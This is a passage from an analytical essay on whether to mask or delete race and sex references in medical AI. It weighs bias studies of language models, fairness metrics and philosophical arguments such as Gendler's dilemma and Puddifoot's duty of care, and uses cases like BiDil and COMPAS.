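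For example, suppose 20% of the patients in a set of notes are Black and 80% are white, and the notes state race for 80% of the Black patients and 20% of the white patients. Black patients whose race isn't stated then make up 4% of all patients, and white patients whose race isn't stated make up 64%, so only about 6% of the unlabelled patients are Black. If a disease affects 10% of the Black patients and 2% of the white patients, the masked model predicts a risk of about 2.5% for everyone. A model trained on notes with every mention of race removed would predict 3.6%, the true average. Masking would therefore underestimate the Black patients' risk by more than removing race from the training notes would.

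Real models only approximate this average, and later training can change how they treat missing information. But the example shows why hiding a label from a model trained with it can give a different result from training a model without the label.

*Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* asked four models to assign a sex to 50 invented patients whose descriptions gave none. The researchers had written the cases so that sex would not affect the initial diagnosis. At the middle randomness setting, GPT-4o-mini answered "female" 70% of the time, DeepSeek 61%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 59% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 36%. The assigned sex also depended on the specialty. All four models made every heart and urology patient male and every rheumatology and blood disease patient female.

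Those last figures come from very few patients. The 50 cases covered 44 specialties, so most specialties had only one case, which each model answered ten times. The models also had to choose a sex, so even a slight lean towards one could produce the same answer every time. When allowed to decline, GPT-4o-mini did so in every case, Claude in 84%, Gemini in 80% and DeepSeek in 58%. A model that can guess a patient's sex on request may not rely on that guess when making a diagnosis.

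The same researchers compared lists of five likely diagnoses for male and female versions of each case. The lists differed by at least one diagnosis in 58% to 78% of comparisons. But they became less similar at higher randomness settings, so some of the difference is probably noise. The researchers conclude that sex still affects diagnosis when models can decline to assign a sex. That doesn't follow, because the diagnosis test always stated the sex. A better test would compare the masked case's diagnoses with those for the male and female versions. If the masked list matched the male list in cardiology and the female list in rheumatology, the model would be filling in the missing sex.

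Comparing care decisions in Omar's labelled and unlabelled cases suggests that masking demographics would reduce unnecessary mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients, a clear benefit. Masking would also make urgent care less common for patients labelled as Black, which is a benefit only if the extra urgency was unnecessary.

A male default could help some women. Krieger and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes ranked anxiety higher when a heart patient was a woman, so a woman whose masked case reads like a man's might get a more accurate diagnosis. The same default would harm her in other cases. Under the usual cut-offs, a haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman but low for a man, so a model that defaults to male could recommend tests she doesn't need. A model that flags the patient's sex as missing would avoid both errors, and the high rates of declining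 suggest that many models could do this if the prompt allowed it.

### Cues that masking leaves in place

Masking removes the label, but the rest of the case can still reveal the patient's group, just as researchers could infer race from redacted notes. Young and Matthews tested whether names have this effect. In half of their second study, they replaced the stated race with names such as Lakisha Washington or Greg Baker. They predicted that the names would expose a bias hidden by the explicit label, because developers train models to be careful with stated race. The names had no detectable effect either, so a masking program that misses a name may do little harm in pain treatment.

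A patient's way of speaking can matter much more. *Same Illness, Different Voice* retold 1,000 exam cases in a clinical voice, a socioeconomic voice that described the illness through money and work troubles, and a cultural voice that used family, tradition and bodily metaphors. The writing instructions forbade demographic labels, so a masking program would have had little to remove. All 12 models were less accurate with the two non-clinical voices. Average accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the socioeconomic one and 53.1% for the cultural one.

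In one case, a patient with Pick's disease, a form of dementia, said, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there." This was written as "no hallucinations" in the clinical version. Eight of 11 models diagnosed Pick's disease correctly from the clinical version, but eight of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, when given the patient's own words. They apparently took the mention of spirits as a symptom, although the patient had denied seeing any.

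The non-clinical versions were more than twice as long as the clinical ones, and most added some medically relevant detail, such as a home remedy. The researchers found that neither difference explained the loss in accuracy. In 84 cases, the socioeconomic version contained the whole original case word for word, and accuracy was still 6.8 percentage points lower than with the clinical voice. But a language model wrote all the retellings, and the researchers describe them as controlled templates, not portraits of real communities. The result shows that models are sensitive to how a case is told, but it doesn't show how much accuracy drops for any real group of patients.

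Telling the models to ignore the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap. More thorough masking worked better. Each model rewrote the patient's account as a clinical case, keeping age, sex, symptoms and test results but dropping money worries, emotion and metaphor, and then answered from the rewritten case alone. Among the 11 models that could do this reliably, the gap fell from 9.8 to 4.7 points, and accuracy for the non-clinical voices rose by 3.9 points.

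Rewriting has its own risk because the models sometimes invented plausible details. It could also remove useful information, such as a patient's money worries. Those may explain why the patient stopped taking a drug, which a doctor would want to know before prescribing a stronger one.

Background details can have the same effect as voice. *AMQA* (Xiao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a set of test questions, since renamed FairMedQA, in which a patient's race, sex or income comes with a short life story. The white version of one cancer patient lives in an affluent suburb and attends a nationally recognised hospital. GPT-4.1 was 14.9 percentage points more accurate on the white versions than on the Black versions, and Qwen-Max was 29.1 points more accurate.

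An older test that changed only the label found racial gaps of 1.1 points for GPT-4-Turbo and 4.2 for GPT-4o. On the new questions, the gaps were 20.1 and 18.7 points. Part of the increase arose because Xiao and colleagues had language models revise each story up to twice if it failed to change GPT-4o-mini's answer. The questions therefore show how far a hostile description can mislead a model, not how often ordinary notes do. Still, a program that removed only the word "Black" would leave the rest of the story in place.

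### Which tasks can do without demographics

Lee and colleagues consider masking reasonable for triage, where they think demographics should not affect who is seen first. They are more cautious about diagnosis and treatment, because some illnesses produce different symptoms in men and women. The triage results support masking race and sex in triage. Masking race in every copy's case hardly changed the accuracy of Wang's teams, and Gemini lost little accuracy even without the patient's age.

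Triage overlaps with diagnosis, though. Lower abdominal pain in a woman of 25 could be an ectopic pregnancy, a pregnancy outside the womb that can cause fatal bleeding. A nurse who knows her sex will order a pregnancy test and may see her sooner. If software hides her sex, the model can warn about this only by checking for it in every patient or asking for more information. A hospital could avoid this problem by masking race but not sex, since the technique doesn't require hiding both.

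The second half of the advice is harder to check because tests usually leave out cases where a patient's demographics might affect the diagnosis. FairMedQA kept 801 of the 1,273 questions it took from the American medical licensing exam. Xiao and colleagues dropped questions that had no patient, needed an image, or involved a patient whose group might affect the correct diagnosis. They then wrote a neutral version of each remaining question, changing "a 67-year-old man" to "a 67-year-old patient" and "his ear" to "their ear". None of the five models tested did significantly better or worse on the neutral versions than on the originals.

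This is good evidence that masking does little harm when the patient's group is irrelevant. The patient in that example has bladder cancer and hearing loss after chemotherapy, and the question is how the drug works, which is the same for a man and a woman. But the selection removed the questions on which masking would be most likely to cause errors, so a blind model could pass the whole test and still misread a woman's blood count. Measuring that loss requires questions whose correct answer changes with the patient's group, which some newer benchmarks include. A simple question of this kind would give a haemoglobin level of 12.5 without the patient's sex, and the only correct response would be to ask for it.

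## Is it fair to treat patients differently by group, and is it fair not to?

Few people object when doctors interpret the same haemoglobin result differently in men and women, but many objected when a kidney formula gave different estimates for Black and white patients with the same creatinine result. Accuracy can't fully explain the different reactions, because the race multiplier was also meant to improve accuracy, and dropping it made the errors for the two groups more unequal. Experiments alone therefore can't settle whether removing demographic references is fair. Most of the relevant arguments come from philosophers and lawyers writing about doctors, courts and universities, and they apply only partly to medical AI.

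### Same symptoms, same care

The simplest argument for removal has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Patients with the same medical need should get the same care.
2. A patient's race makes no difference to medical need.
3. So patients with the same symptoms should get the same care whatever their race, and a model has no legitimate use for the word.

Starr (2023), in *Statistical Discrimination*, objects on similar grounds to diagnostic formulas that make it harder for Black patients to get care than for other patients with identical symptoms. Starr notes that the US Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to let statistics about groups excuse otherwise illegal discrimination against individuals, and that medicine seems to ignore this.

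Patients with the same symptoms can have different needs, so the argument for treating equal needs equally doesn't justify treating equal symptoms equally. Puddifoot, in *Stereotyping Patients* (2019), describes a poor patient in a city where bad housing has exposed people in deprived areas to lead. The patient has headaches, high blood pressure and trouble concentrating, which fit many conditions. A doctor who knows the patient's background may quickly think of lead poisoning, while one who doesn't may never test for it. A patient from a rich suburb could have the same symptoms but a much lower chance of lead poisoning, so giving both the same care would ignore a difference in need.

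In that example, though, the useful fact is the patient's housing, and a blood test answers the question. Starr's objection is strong where race stands in for something a doctor could ask about or measure, especially if using race delays care, as the old kidney formula did for Black patients who needed transplants. The objection is much weaker for sex and age, which often change what a symptom or test result means.

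### Judging the person, not the group

Supreme Court justices have often said that the state must treat each citizen as an individual, not merely as a member of a racial or other group. If doctors owe patients the same respect, and if a prediction based on race treats a patient merely as a member of a group, then a medical model must not have access to the patient's race.

In *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness* (2020), Eidelson accepts that people deserve respect as individuals but denies that this rules out predictions from race. In his view, people are individuals in the morally important sense because they are autonomous: they shape their own lives through their choices. Anyone who judges a person's character must therefore give reasonable weight to evidence of those choices, but never has to leave out true and relevant facts. Judging someone only by race is disrespectful, but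 that doesn't mean race must be excluded when the judge also considers everything else.

Ignoring race can even lead to a worse judgement of the individual. Eidelson gives the example of a graduate school that treats close contact with professors as a sign of intellectual curiosity. Experiments show that professors reply more readily when white men approach them. The same record of contact therefore shows more initiative in a Black woman than in a white man, and an admissions committee that doesn't know applicants' race and sex will underrate her. Medical notes raise the same problem. Adam and colleagues found the word "demanding" more than twice as often in New York nurses' notes on Black patients as in those on white patients. A model without data on race has to treat the word the same way in every note, whereas a model with that data could at least learn to give it less weight in notes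 on Black patients.

Eidelson was writing about American constitutional law, and his theory fits some medical judgements better than others. A patient's character partly determines whether she will take her tablets as prescribed, and if she has taken them reliably for ten years, that record should outweigh any statistic about her group. But her choices have no effect on whether she carries a gene variant, so when a doctor is estimating that, respect for her autonomy gives no reason either to use her ancestry or to ignore it.

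Eidelson also thinks police officials should avoid racial profiling even where the statistics are accurate, because it expresses such a history of contempt and causes such hurt. Suspecting a patient of drug abuse because of her race seems to be a medical equivalent. A developer who followed Eidelson would have a reason to suppress the association between race and drug abuse even if the statistics were accurate, but not the association between African descent and sickle cell disease.

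A more practical objection is that group averages are a poor guide to any one patient. Puddifoot cites American figures in which 41% of Black people and 27% of white people have high blood pressure. A doctor who assumed that every Black patient had it would be wrong about 59% of them. That is a good reason to measure each patient's blood pressure, which takes a minute. But it doesn't justify hiding race from a model that has to make a prediction without the measurement, because the model will then use the average for everybody, which is even less specific.

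### Does using race teach people that it is biological?

In *From race-based to race-conscious medicine*, Cerdeña, Plaisime and Tsai (2020) object to what doctors and students learn when medicine uses race. According to the Yale Daily News, they call current medicine race-based because physicians often infer that race has inherent biological significance, although it is a social construct. The argument for removal is that doctors and students learn this false belief from formulas and textbooks that include race, that it leads to worse care, and that medicine should therefore stop teaching it.

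A prediction can use race without assuming anything about biology. Zink and colleagues' model, for example, used it to account for less informative family histories. But a language model also produces explanations, which doctors and patients may believe. Users learn little from a race term buried in a risk calculator's code, but if a chatbot tells thousands of people that a disease is "more prevalent in" Black patients, with no reason given, they could easily conclude that the cause is genetic.

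Cerdeña and colleagues propose race-conscious medicine, in which doctors regard racism, not race, as a cause of illness and still use race to find and reduce unequal care. Their argument supports removing from training text the claims that treat race as biological, but no list of words can identify those claims. Deleting racial terms would work against their proposal because it would also remove the evidence of unequal care.

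Scientists were already disputing the use of race in medicine in March 2003, when the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed two opposing articles. In *The Importance of Race and Ethnic Background in Biomedical Research and Clinical Practice*, Esteban Burchard and colleagues argued that racial and ethnic groups differ in how often they carry medically important gene variants. They warned that ignoring race would harm the minorities it was supposed to protect. In *Race and Genomics*, Richard Cooper, Jay Kaufman and Ryk Ward argued that nobody had shown continental race to be a useful guide to the genetics of disease or drug response.

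Both sides could agree that a direct genetic test is better than a racial label, but they disagreed about what doctors should do when no test is available. Cheaper genetic testing has since weakened the argument for using race as a stopgap. But most large genetic studies have recruited mainly people of European descent, so the tests are often least informative for the patients Burchard and colleagues were worried about.

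### BiDil

The heart drug BiDil is a hard case for both sides. It combines two older medicines, isosorbide dinitrate and hydralazine. In 2005, the US Food and Drug Administration approved it for heart failure in patients who identify as Black, its first approval of a drug for one racial group. The main evidence was a trial called A-HeFT, in which 1,050 Black patients took either BiDil or a placebo, usually on top of standard treatment. During the trial, 10.2% of the placebo group died, compared with 6.2% of the BiDil group, or about one death prevented for every 25 patients treated.

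The trial enrolled only Black patients, so it showed that the drug helps them but not that it helps them more than it helps other patients. Its sponsors chose this design after a reanalysis of older trials suggested a greater benefit in Black patients. They also had a financial incentive, since the patent on using the drug in Black patients lasted until 2020, thirteen years longer than the patent on its general use.

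Critics of the approval said it turned a social category into a biological one. Supporters said that refusing approval would have kept a life-saving drug from the only people in whom a trial had proved this benefit. Both points are reasonable because they concern different claims. The trial showed that the drug reduced deaths among Black patients, but it could not test the hypothesis that their bodies respond differently to the drug.

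A program that deleted "Black" from the trial report would leave "In a trial of patients with heart failure, the drug reduced deaths". A model trained on that sentence might recommend BiDil to everyone with heart failure. This could save lives if the drug works equally well in all groups, or cause headaches and dizziness without any benefit if it doesn't, but the recommendation would go beyond the evidence either way. If the program kept the word, a model could instead treat the drug as effective only in Black patients and never suggest it to a white patient who has run out of other options. The demographic reference here records who took part in the trial, and readers need that fact even to criticise the approval.

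### Gendler's dilemma

Gendler (2011), in *On the epistemic costs of implicit bias*, argues that people who reject racism face a conflict between fairness and good reasoning. She begins with a puzzle about base rates, meaning how common something is before anyone looks at the particular case. A pilot identifies an attacking fighter plane as Cambodian. Tests show that he identifies planes correctly 80% of the time, but 85% of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and only 15% are Cambodian. The chance that the plane was Cambodian is 41%, though most people put it well above half. Out of 100 planes, he would correctly identify 12 of the 15 Cambodian ones and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese ones for Cambodian, so only 12 of the 29 planes he called Cambodian would be.

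Good reasoning requires base rates. But in a society structured by race, some base rates differ between races, and people who learn them will also form automatic associations that they may reject. Gendler concludes that living in such a society "appears to make it impossible to be both rational and equitable", because people must either ignore relevant statistics or spend effort suppressing associations they reject.

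Gendler describes experiments by the psychologist Jennifer Richeson that measured this effort. White students talked politely to a Black or a white experimenter, then named the colours in which words were printed. This is hard when the word "red" is printed in blue, and people do it worse when they are mentally tired. Students who had talked to the Black experimenter did worse, especially if an earlier test had found that they readily associated Black people with negative words.

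Gendler's examples come from crime and social life, and one of them suggests that the dilemma is less severe than she thinks. In 1995, the historian John Hope Franklin hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was one of very few Black members. A woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. Gendler suggests that her guess that he was an attendant may have been statistically reasonable, because nearly all the attendants were Black. But every attendant wore a uniform, and Franklin wore a suit. If attendants never wear suits, there is no chance that a man in a suit is an attendant, however many of the Black men in the building work there. The woman let a base rate override much better evidence, and correcting that mistake would have made her both more rational and fairer.

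Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, replies more generally that even an accurate stereotype can distort how people handle other evidence, so someone who avoids automatic stereotyping will often end up with more accurate beliefs overall. One of her examples is a scientific employer who removes applicants' gender before reading their applications. Most senior scientists in the example are men, so the employer gives up the use of a true statistic but avoids the errors that come with it.

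Two years later, Puddifoot rejected the same remedy for medicine. She opposes taking a patient's social group out of their file because she thinks that, unlike a job applicant's, it is often evidence the doctor needs. She does identify similar distortions in doctors, who may listen less to a patient from a group they associate with non-compliance, or notice the symptoms that fit a stereotype and miss the rest. They may also count the same fact twice. Suppose that diseases X, Y and Z would explain a symptom equally well, and that their chances in the patient's group are 50%, 25% and 25%. The symptom doesn't favour any of them, so these chances should stay the same. A doctor who thinks the symptom looks twice as much like X, because X is common in the group, will raise the chance of X to 67%, counting the group's risk once as a base rate and again when judging the symptom.

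Richeson's results don't apply to a language model, because it doesn't get tired, but the rest of the dilemma does. A developer can keep the statistics out of the model by deleting the text, or let the model learn them and try to control when it uses them. Philosophers who answer Gendler mostly prefer the second approach. *Implicit racial bias and epistemic pessimism* points out that people don't activate everything they have stored, and can arrange their surroundings so that nothing triggers the harmful associations. Masking similarly keeps a model from encountering those triggers.

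Madva likewise argues in *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias* that the problem is how easily stereotypes come to mind, not knowing them. In *Stereotyping, Rationality, & the Cognitive Architecture of Virtue*, Madva adds that people who had never heard of a stereotype could not recognise when it was harming someone else. A model trained without demographic references would have the same limitation. But controlling the influence of stereotypes is harder than these replies suggest, because masked cases still contain clues to the patient's group, and telling models to ignore race has sometimes made them react to it more.

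### When nobody can sort the good associations from the bad

Developers could also defend deletion as a precaution. A model learns sound and prejudiced associations together, nobody can reliably separate them, and the prejudiced ones can do serious harm, so deleting both kinds is safer.

Puddifoot provides some of the best evidence that useful medical associations are hard to separate from stereotypes. Thinking of a patient as African American may remind a doctor of sickle cell disease, but it may also bring up the stereotype that such patients are uncooperative. In one experiment she describes, doctors recognised the names of certain diseases faster after a Black face flashed up too briefly for them to notice. Of the 36 diseases that doctors had named as typical of African Americans, the genetic ones tended to be more common in that group, but the behavioural ones, such as drug abuse, did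 not.

The researchers could sort those 36 diseases by checking them against health statistics, but this often isn't possible. Chen and colleagues found usable official figures for only 15 of the 89 diseases in Cross-Care.

Even so, uncertainty alone doesn't favour deletion. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, a blind model did exactly as much harm when the recorded difference was real as an aware model did when it was false. Deleting associations as a precaution makes sense only if there is reason to think that the harm from keeping a bad one is more likely or worse than the harm from losing a good one. There is some evidence of this for race, because models' rankings of disease by race were barely better than chance. Models usually get the direction of sex differences right, so deleting references to sex is more likely to remove useful information.

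### The duty to the patient

Puddifoot's main argument against ignoring a patient's social group is that doctors take on a responsibility to do everything reasonable to judge their patients' needs correctly. Sometimes they judge better if they consider the patient's group. A doctor who deliberately ignores it in those cases is failing the patient, even if the motive is equality. The philosopher Andy Egan had answered Gendler by saying that people should accept some inaccurate judgements for the sake of fairness. Puddifoot replies that a doctor who followed this advice could fairly face a charge of negligence.

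Whether it is reasonable to leave out demographic information depends on how much the information helps. Coots and colleagues found that adding race to three risk calculators left at least 95% of decisions unchanged and produced small benefits, so a doctor who leaves race out of them is hardly negligent. The duty to include a fact is much stronger when omitting it could lead to a dangerous mistake, as when a model's input doesn't show that a patient with abdominal pain could be pregnant.

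Puddifoot admits that doctors would sometimes make better decisions if they didn't know the patient's group, and says how often this happens is an open question. She thinks doctors can't act on this, because they would have to know the group to decide whether to ignore it, and they usually find out anyway when they meet the patient. But a hospital can test software on the same 1,000 past cases with and without the group label, compare both sets of answers with what happened to the patients, and choose the better policy for each task. If a hospital could run this test and doesn't, the duty of care arguably falls on it as well as on the doctor.

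She proposes giving doctors more time. She cites an experiment in which male doctors prescribed opioids less often to Black patients than to white ones when the doctors also had to do a memory task under time pressure. More reasoning has had mixed effects on bias in language models. The reasoning model o3-mini showed no significant bias in one triage test, but when asked to invent cases, it exaggerated the share of Black patients even more than GPT-4 had.

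### Who becomes the default

Puddifoot also argues that the people most exposed to stereotypes would lose the most if demographic details were removed from patient files. Without information about the patient's group, a doctor or model has to rely on a general norm, which mostly reflects the majority. Minority patients whose risks differ from that norm are therefore the most likely to get a wrong diagnosis.

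Simple arithmetic supports her. Suppose a minority makes up a share s of all patients, its risk is d higher than everyone else's, and a blind model has no other clues and predicts the overall average. Then

error for each minority patient = (1 − s) × d

error for each other patient = s × d

With the blood pressure figures above, d is 14 percentage points. If Black patients make up 12% of the total and all other patients have the white rate, the model predicts 28.7% for everyone. That is 12.3 points too low for Black patients and 1.7 points too high for everyone else.

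The total error is the same for both groups, s × (1 − s) × d. The minority has far fewer people, so the error per person is more than seven times as large as in the majority. Whether this is unfair depends on whether a few large errors are worse than many small ones. In medicine they usually are, because a large error often changes the treatment and a small one seldom does.

This argument assumes that the difference between groups is real. If a minority appears to have less of a disease only because doctors have underdiagnosed it, removing demographic references can help that group. Removing them doesn't correct other faults in the record, such as inaccurate oxygen readings, but a correction can also be wrong, as the old race multiplier for estimating kidney function was.

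### Using race to interpret other evidence

*Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (Hellman, 2020) distinguishes two ways a program could use race. It could set different thresholds, for example by calling white people high-risk at a score of six and Black people at a score of eight. Or it could use different tracks, where the program uses race to choose which other information to count. Suppose unstable housing predicts reoffending among white defendants but not among Black defendants. A program with two tracks would count housing only for white defendants, so that everyone's prediction depends on facts that are informative about them.

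Hellman thinks American constitutional law forbids different thresholds but probably allows different tracks. Her examples come from criminal justice, but medicine has close parallels. Zink and colleagues' race-aware model, for example, uses different tracks because it gives family history less weight for Black patients. The moral version of her argument is that patients have no grounds to complain about a model that uses race only to interpret the other evidence more accurately.

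A white patient and a Black patient who both report a relative with bowel cancer will get different scores because of their race, and one of them may miss a screening test as a result. The distinction between changing the threshold and changing the weight of an answer matters little to that person. The better defence of using race is that it makes the score more accurate. That has to be shown for each group, since Suriyakumar and colleagues found that including group labels made some groups' predictions worse.

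### Who bears the errors

Hellman discusses COMPAS, a program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2016 that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely reoffenders almost twice as often as white ones. The program's maker replied that a given score meant the same thing for both groups, because Black and white people with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both claims were right, and computer scientists have since proved that no imperfect test can meet both standards of fairness when the groups' underlying rates differ.

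A medical example shows why. Let p be the share of a group that is ill, c the share of ill patients a model catches, and v the share of flagged patients who really are ill. Then

share of healthy patients flagged = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Suppose a model catches 80% of the ill patients in each of two groups, and half of the patients it flags in each group are ill. If the disease affects 20% of the first group and 10% of the second, the model raises false alarms for 20% of the healthy patients in the first group and 8.9% in the second. A developer can make those two rates equal only by letting the share of flagged patients who are ill differ between the groups, or by catching a smaller share of the ill in one group than in the other. Removing demographic references doesn't avoid this conflict. It also arose with COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, although none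 of its 137 questions asked about race.

Hellman argues that what a score means matters for what people should believe, while fairness mostly concerns what they do. She therefore compares the ratio of false alarms to missed cases across groups. If the ratio differs, the program may be unfair, and its users have a reason to check the data. The table shows her measure for Khor and colleagues' bowel cancer models, calculated from the error rates they reported.

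| Group | False alarms per missed recurrence, blind model | False alarms per missed recurrence, aware model |
|---|---|---|
| White | 212 | 77 |
| Black | 49 | 67 |
| Hispanic | 39 | 55 |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 45 | 358 |

A group with a higher rate of recurrence would normally have more false alarms for each missed case. The blind model showed the opposite pattern, which suggests that it underestimated the risk for minority patients and that its predictions were more cautious for white patients. Adding race brought the ratios for three of the four groups much closer together. The figure of 358 is unreliable because it depends on about one missed case.

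Hellman also denies that a benefit to other members of a group can make up for unfairness to those whom a program scores. She imagines an exam that gives well-prepared men bad grades, which helps less-prepared men who compete with them for jobs. That benefit doesn't make the exam fair to the well-prepared men. Her argument is a problem for people who accept worse predictions for Black patients now in the hope that medicine without race will weaken racism in society. Even if they are right, on Hellman's view they would still owe something to a patient whose cancer the model missed.

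One of Hellman's concerns does favour caution about using accurate statistics. If a parole board keeps people in prison longer because they were abused as children, and abuse does predict reoffending, using that history makes the board's decisions more accurate but also adds to an earlier wrong. Hellman calls this compounding injustice. Group differences in health often come from earlier wrongs too, such as bad housing or poor care.

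In medicine, however, a high risk score often brings help. Offering earlier diabetes testing to a group at higher risk repairs some of the past harm. A prediction adds to the injustice when it leads a doctor to withhold care, as when a calculator's predictions discouraged Black women from attempting a vaginal birth because earlier Black patients had succeeded less often. The fairness of using a demographic label can therefore depend on whether the model is used to offer screening or to ration operations.

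### Should patients decide?

A patient might reasonably expect a say in whether a model uses her race. The argument for asking her is that the information is hers, she bears the consequences, and people differ on whether they would want it used.

Public opinion depends on how the question is put. Gendler describes a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and colleagues about insurers who charge more in high-risk neighbourhoods. Most participants accepted this at first but rejected it after learning that the neighbourhoods were also largely Black. In the survey by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, support for using race to predict crime doubled when it made the prediction more accurate, but stayed below half. Neither study asked patients about their own care. People may feel differently about a prediction that could help them than about one that increases someone's insurance bill or prison term.

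Asking would also respect what some patients want to say. Eidelson describes how the legal scholars Devon Carbado and Cheryl Harris adapted a university application essay from Barack Obama's memoir. Once they removed every reference to race, the story no longer made sense. A patient who writes to a chatbot, "I'm a Black woman and two doctors have told me the pain is in my head", has chosen to mention her race because it is part of her complaint. A masking program would remove the reason she gave for distrusting the earlier diagnoses.

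Other patients would prefer not to disclose their race. Puddifoot notes that people who expect a doctor to stereotype them may also withhold symptoms and history, so letting them leave out their race could make them more open about everything else. Suriyakumar and colleagues' standard, that everyone who gives personal information should get predictions at least as good as they would without giving it, would make disclosure an informed choice. Patients who decline may still reveal their race through other facts, so this isn't a complete solution. Few patients can judge whether a model's predictions for them will be better with the information, so the hospital would have to tell them.

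### A choice made once for everyone

A hospital that masks race can ask its patients first and stop masking later, but a developer who deletes demographic references from pretraining text cannot ask those patients first and can undo the deletion only by training the model again. The deletion affects every hospital, doctor and patient who uses the model, including those who would have chosen otherwise. If a decision needs stronger reasons when nobody else can reverse it, then deletion from pretraining needs stronger reasons than masking.

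Someone who favours deletion could answer that keeping the references is also a choice made once for everyone. The developer chose which websites, journals and forums to include, and no patient agreed to a model that learned about Black people from those sources. Any prejudice the model picks up affects every user too. Individual doctors' prejudices vary, so a patient can seek a second opinion, but two hospitals that use the same model will tend to make the same mistake.

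The two choices still differ in how users can correct for them later. If a model has learned too many associations with race, a doctor can mask the patient's race, although some clues will get through. A doctor can also add a fact or two to the prompt, such as the results of the BiDil trial, if the model never learned what "Black" means in a patient's history, but only if the doctor already knows which facts are missing.

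## What are the alternatives to blanket removal, and what do the rules require?

Deletion and masking remove useful associations along with harmful ones. A developer who wants a model to keep the link between African descent and sickle cell disease, but not the one between Black patients and drug abuse, needs a more selective method. The five main options are to correct the outcomes the model learns to predict, replace the group label with whatever causes the difference, allow the label only for listed tasks, instruct the model, or edit the features inside it.

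### Correcting outcomes and replacing labels

When a model predicts a recorded outcome, a developer can start by checking how well that outcome reflects patients' health. The developer compares each available outcome with a more direct measure of health in every group, then retrains the model on the one that matches it best. Obermeyer and colleagues nearly doubled the Black share of the highest-scoring patients when they trained the model to predict chronic illness instead of cost. This is strong evidence for the method, but the method only addresses label bias, and the new outcome can have the same fault as the old one. A count of chronic illnesses depends on diagnoses, so a patient who rarely sees a doctor may look healthier than she is.

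A language model has no single outcome to replace, so this method would mean correcting its training text, for example by updating every document that presents the old kidney multiplier as current practice. This could remove the outdated advice without removing the word "Black" from the corpus. But clinicians can't read billions of documents, and a model that checked them instead might have learned the same outdated medicine.

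Replacing a group label takes more medical knowledge. The developer works out why the groups differ, measures that cause, adds it to the model, and tests whether the label still improves the predictions. If it doesn't, the developer can drop the label. Cystatin C comes close to making the label unnecessary for estimating kidney function. In Zink's bowel cancer data, race still improved the predictions after the researchers had added education, income and insurance.

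A developer who skips the test may drop the label too early. Suppose a disease affects 10% of a minority and 4% of everyone else, and measured deprivation explains half of that six-point difference, leaving three points unexplained. If the minority makes up 12% of patients, a model that receives deprivation but not race will still underestimate the minority's risk by about 2.6 points (0.88 × 3).

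In clinical notes, this method would replace "Han Chinese" with "carries HLA-B\*15:02", the gene variant behind the dangerous reaction to carbamazepine. It fails if nobody has tested the patient, because the edit then removes a reason to test without replacing it.

### Allowing group information only for listed tasks

A hospital can also keep demographics in separate fields and decide which tasks may use them. For example, its software might give a model the patient's age and sex for interpreting a blood test, but withhold race for setting a triage level. The evidence for this approach is mostly indirect. Hiding race from every model in a triage team hardly changed accuracy, and race changed at most 5% of decisions in the three risk calculators that Coots and colleagues studied, so leaving race out of such tasks should make little difference. Nobody seems to have tested a complete list of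 which tasks may use which fields in a working hospital.

The method works best when the software performs one task. A doctor who asks a chatbot about a patient with stomach pain may want a likely diagnosis, a drug dose and a judgement of urgency in the same conversation. Once the model has received the patient's sex for the dose, it can also use that information to judge urgency. The hospital could send each task as a separate request, but it would then have to keep answers from requests that include the patient's sex out of requests that omit it.

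Even a single question can be hard to place on the list. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs Reveal and Mitigate Racial Biases of LLMs in Healthcare?*, asked models whether patients were at risk of uterine fibroids (benign growths in the womb) and treated race as irrelevant to the answer. They acknowledge that fibroids are more common in Black women, but they wanted the model to find evidence in the patient's own history rather than repeat what is common in her group.

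That is reasonable if the doctor wants a search of the record. If the doctor wants to know how likely the patient is to have fibroids, her demographic group is relevant, at least until a scan shows whether she has them. A doctor might type "Is this patient at risk of fibroids?" for either purpose, so the list would have to depend on which one the doctor meant.

### Telling the model to ignore groups

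The easiest option is for a hospital to add an instruction such as "Do not make assumptions about the patient based on their race" to every request and change nothing else. In the triage tests described earlier, similar instructions made some models react more strongly to race or gender. Even an instruction that works may stop the model from making distinctions it should make.

Most fairness tests can't detect this. A review by Wang and colleagues found that a blind model could pass 32 of 37 earlier benchmarks. They wrote eight benchmarks that can detect the problem, each with 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of the questions the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. One question asks whether a clothing shop that bans headwear at work might refuse to let a job applicant wear a baseball cap, a hijab, or either. The answer is the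 cap, because American law requires employers to make reasonable allowances for religious practice.

Four of the benchmarks are about facts, such as which groups are overrepresented in an occupation. The other four depend on a stated value, such as the view that an assumption does more harm when it matches a stereotype. The researchers score each benchmark from six counts:

| Question | Model picks group 1 | Model picks group 2 | Model picks "no difference" |
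|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 is the right answer | A | B | C |
| "No difference" is the right answer | D | E | F |

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

DiffAware (difference awareness) is the share of real differences that the model identifies. CtxtAware (contextual awareness) falls when the model reports differences where there are none. A perfect model scores 1 on both, and random guessing scores about one third. A model that always answers "no difference" scores 0 on DiffAware and has no CtxtAware score, because the formula becomes 0/0.

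A developer needs both scores. Suppose sex changes the right answer to 1,000 questions about blood tests and makes no difference to another 1,000. A model gets 700 of the first set right and wrongly distinguishes between men and women in 200 of the second. Its DiffAware is 0.70 and its CtxtAware is 700/900, or 0.78. The developer then tells it to ignore sex, and the two counts fall to 200 and 50. CtxtAware rises to 0.80, but DiffAware falls to 0.20 because the model now fails most of the questions where sex matters.

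Wang and colleagues compare CtxtAware to precision, the share of a model's positive answers that are correct, but its formula leaves out B, the cases where a model correctly answers that two groups differ but picks the wrong one. Only DiffAware penalises a model for answering that men have the lower normal haemoglobin level.

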